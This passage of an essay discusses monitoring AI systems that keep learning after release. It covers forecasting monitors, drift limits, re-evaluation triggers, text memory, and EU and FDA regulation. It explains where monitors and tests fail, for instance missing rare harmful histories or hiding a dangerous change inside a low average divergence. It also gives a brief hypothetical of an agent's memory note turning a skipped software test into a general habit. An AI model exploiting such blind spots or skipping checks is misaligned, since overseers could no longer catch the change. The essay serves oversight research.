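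The proposal begins before release, in a sandbox where copies of the system go through long series of interactions. The inputs can follow a script, come from simulated users who react to the system, or depend on the system's own choices. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning and measure what each copy can do and how it tends to behave.

The evaluators then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts behaviour from a system's current state and its expected inputs. For example, 500 copies of a tutoring assistant might go through a simulated school year. If copies that met frequent objections in one month refused fewer dangerous requests in the next, the monitor could warn about real copies with a similar history.

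Forecasts may fail if small differences grow quickly. If the difference between two copies of a model doubled with each session, a difference of 0.1% would grow to about 100% in ten sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about three sessions.

A sandbox can also miss rare outcomes. Suppose one user history in 1,000 leads to lasting harmful behaviour. A test of 300 random histories would miss the problem about 74% of the time, and a test of 3,000 about 5% of the time. With 100 million users, about 100,000 could have such a history. An attacker could also search for one, so the simulations need to include people or programs that try to cause harm.

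Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast, for example with update rules that make different copies converge. Exponential decay is a simple rule of this kind. If two averages start at different values but receive the same data, each step multiplies the difference between them by λ. With λ = 0.99, about 1.2% of the difference remains after 440 steps. The averages converge because the rule gradually removes the influence of their starting values. In a language model, a similar rule could also erase earlier safety training.

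So far this is mainly a research plan. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one working forecast, by Bigelow and colleagues, of how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its prompt. Forecasting months of changes to a model's weights is much harder, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for some systems. They recommend starting with the memory features already in use, which would at least show how far ahead forecasts can be accurate.

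### Limits, logs and separate parts

The Oxford essay also lists several possible safeguards but describes none of them as fully developed. One is to limit how far a model may drift from the version that passed its evaluation, and to evaluate it again if it exceeds that limit. The difficulty is choosing how to measure drift. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, the change in output probabilities predicted forgetting well, but the distance the weights moved predicted it poorly.

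The average KL divergence can still be low after a dangerous change. If the divergence is 5 on one prompt in 1,000 and zero on the rest, the average is only 0.005. The developer should therefore set separate limits for subjects such as refusals, medical advice and honesty, and measure each subject's divergence from the anchor.

Faults are easier to investigate if the developer logs the data and settings used in each update and saves checkpoints along with the log. The developer can then find the last checkpoint without the fault and examine the updates that followed. But an update can affect the model in ways its data doesn't suggest, as when training on school maths problems weakened safety. Detailed logs of users' conversations also create a privacy risk.

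Another proposal is to keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the system and let another part learn. Freezing some of the weights is not enough, because the weights still being trained can change the output, as they do in LoRA. A separate filter on the model's outputs is more independent, since training the model does not change the filter. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that filters may miss new abilities or detect them too late, so the developer still has to update and test the filter.

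Re-evaluation triggers seem the most practical of these measures today. A developer could run a short test on every version and a full evaluation when the short test's score crosses a limit, when the model gains a new tool, or when 30 days have passed since the last full evaluation. The 30-day rule matters because the short test detects only the changes it covers. Developers have an incentive to choose loose limits, so outside evaluators should help set them.

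The essay expresses hope that researchers will eventually be able to monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals after every update. This could reveal damage before the model's answers change, but the methods are not yet mature.

### Learning stored as text

Many systems learn without changing their weights. After a task, an AI agent can save a note about what worked and load it into a later prompt. The Oxford essay treats this kind of learning as a much easier safety problem. A developer can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

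| | Notes stored as text | Learning stored in weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out what the system learned | Read the notes | Test the model's behaviour |
| Reversing a change | Delete the note and any notes derived from it | Restore a checkpoint or retrain |
| Who is affected | Users whose sessions load the note | Everyone who uses the weights |
| Effect on other tasks | Only when the note is in the prompt | Possible on any prompt |

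Deleting an agent's original note may not remove its influence. Suppose an agent records that one customer allowed it to skip software tests, and later summarises several notes as "customers prefer quick fixes without tests". If the developer deletes only the first note, the summary remains. Each note should therefore record which earlier notes it came from. A store of notes shared between users also needs the same source limits as training data, because one user's note could affect many others.

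Text memories also face a trade-off between stability and plasticity. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests this in coding, research and language reasoning with two kinds of task sequence. In controlled sequences, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones, which ordinary sequences don't guarantee.

The memory designs differed clearly in how well they learned on the controlled sequences, but hardly at all on the ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. A design that performs well when old solutions are useful can therefore do harm when they are not. Developers should test both situations and compare the results with those of the same agent without memory.

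*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measures the two sides of the stability-plasticity trade-off separately, using several variants of a task presented in turn. Stability is the gain on the first example of a new variant, before the system has had any feedback on it, and plasticity is the gain as feedback arrives. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a system that kept a notepad of observations was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. Systems that kept earlier attempts in the prompt were among the most plastic. The stability score measures how well useful lessons carry over to a new variant, so a good score does not show that the system still performs well on the old ones.

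Notes can also get worse as a model keeps rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares agents that revise their lessons batch by batch with agents that process all the same experience together. The batch-by-batch agents scored 17 to 38 points lower. This resembles the gap between sequential and joint training, although no weights changed. Keeping the original records, as replay does, would let a developer rebuild the lessons from scratch.

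A lesson that is correct for one task may be wrong for another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a shared memory that adds a rule for repairing one kind of programming error to the prompt for repairing a different kind. Limiting each rule to the tasks it came from reduces this risk, but also prevents the rule from helping with other tasks.

Even so, some memory is usually better than none. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds, using two agent programs with various memory systems. Every configuration with memory beat the same program without it. But adding a separate memory system to the program's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons, so developers should try the built-in notes first.

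Text cannot replace training entirely, because the model can use only the notes it finds and can fit in its prompt. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes text memory as the fast half of learning, which still needs a slower process that moves lasting lessons into the weights. A cautious developer could first store new lessons as text, then train only on those that people have checked and that have proved useful for some time.

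### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. For example, a lending model that wrongly rejects everyone from one district receives no repayment data from that district to correct the mistake.

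Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. According to Recital 155, monitoring after release is key to addressing the risks of such systems.

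These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them after delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

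The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to planned changes in medical devices. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new marketing submission for each one.

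A plan for a device that detects fractures might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the device still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. Extending the device to detect tumours would fall outside that plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new submission. However, FDA guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities, according to an agency statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

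Both approaches suit scheduled retraining better than open-ended learning from each user, because a developer has to describe the changes in advance. A plan should also set its limits relative to the version the regulator reviewed. If the limits were relative only to the previous version, each update in the slide from 90% to 80% could comply.

Wilf-Townsend raises two further difficulties. Some rules, including parts of the AI Act and California's SB 53, apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but a model could gain dangerous abilities later through use. Responsibility for harm may also be unclear. Suppose a lab builds a model that does not discriminate, another company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's ordinary use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but is probably the least able to detect it. Saved checkpoints and a log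 of updates would at least let a court establish when the discrimination began and which data came before it.
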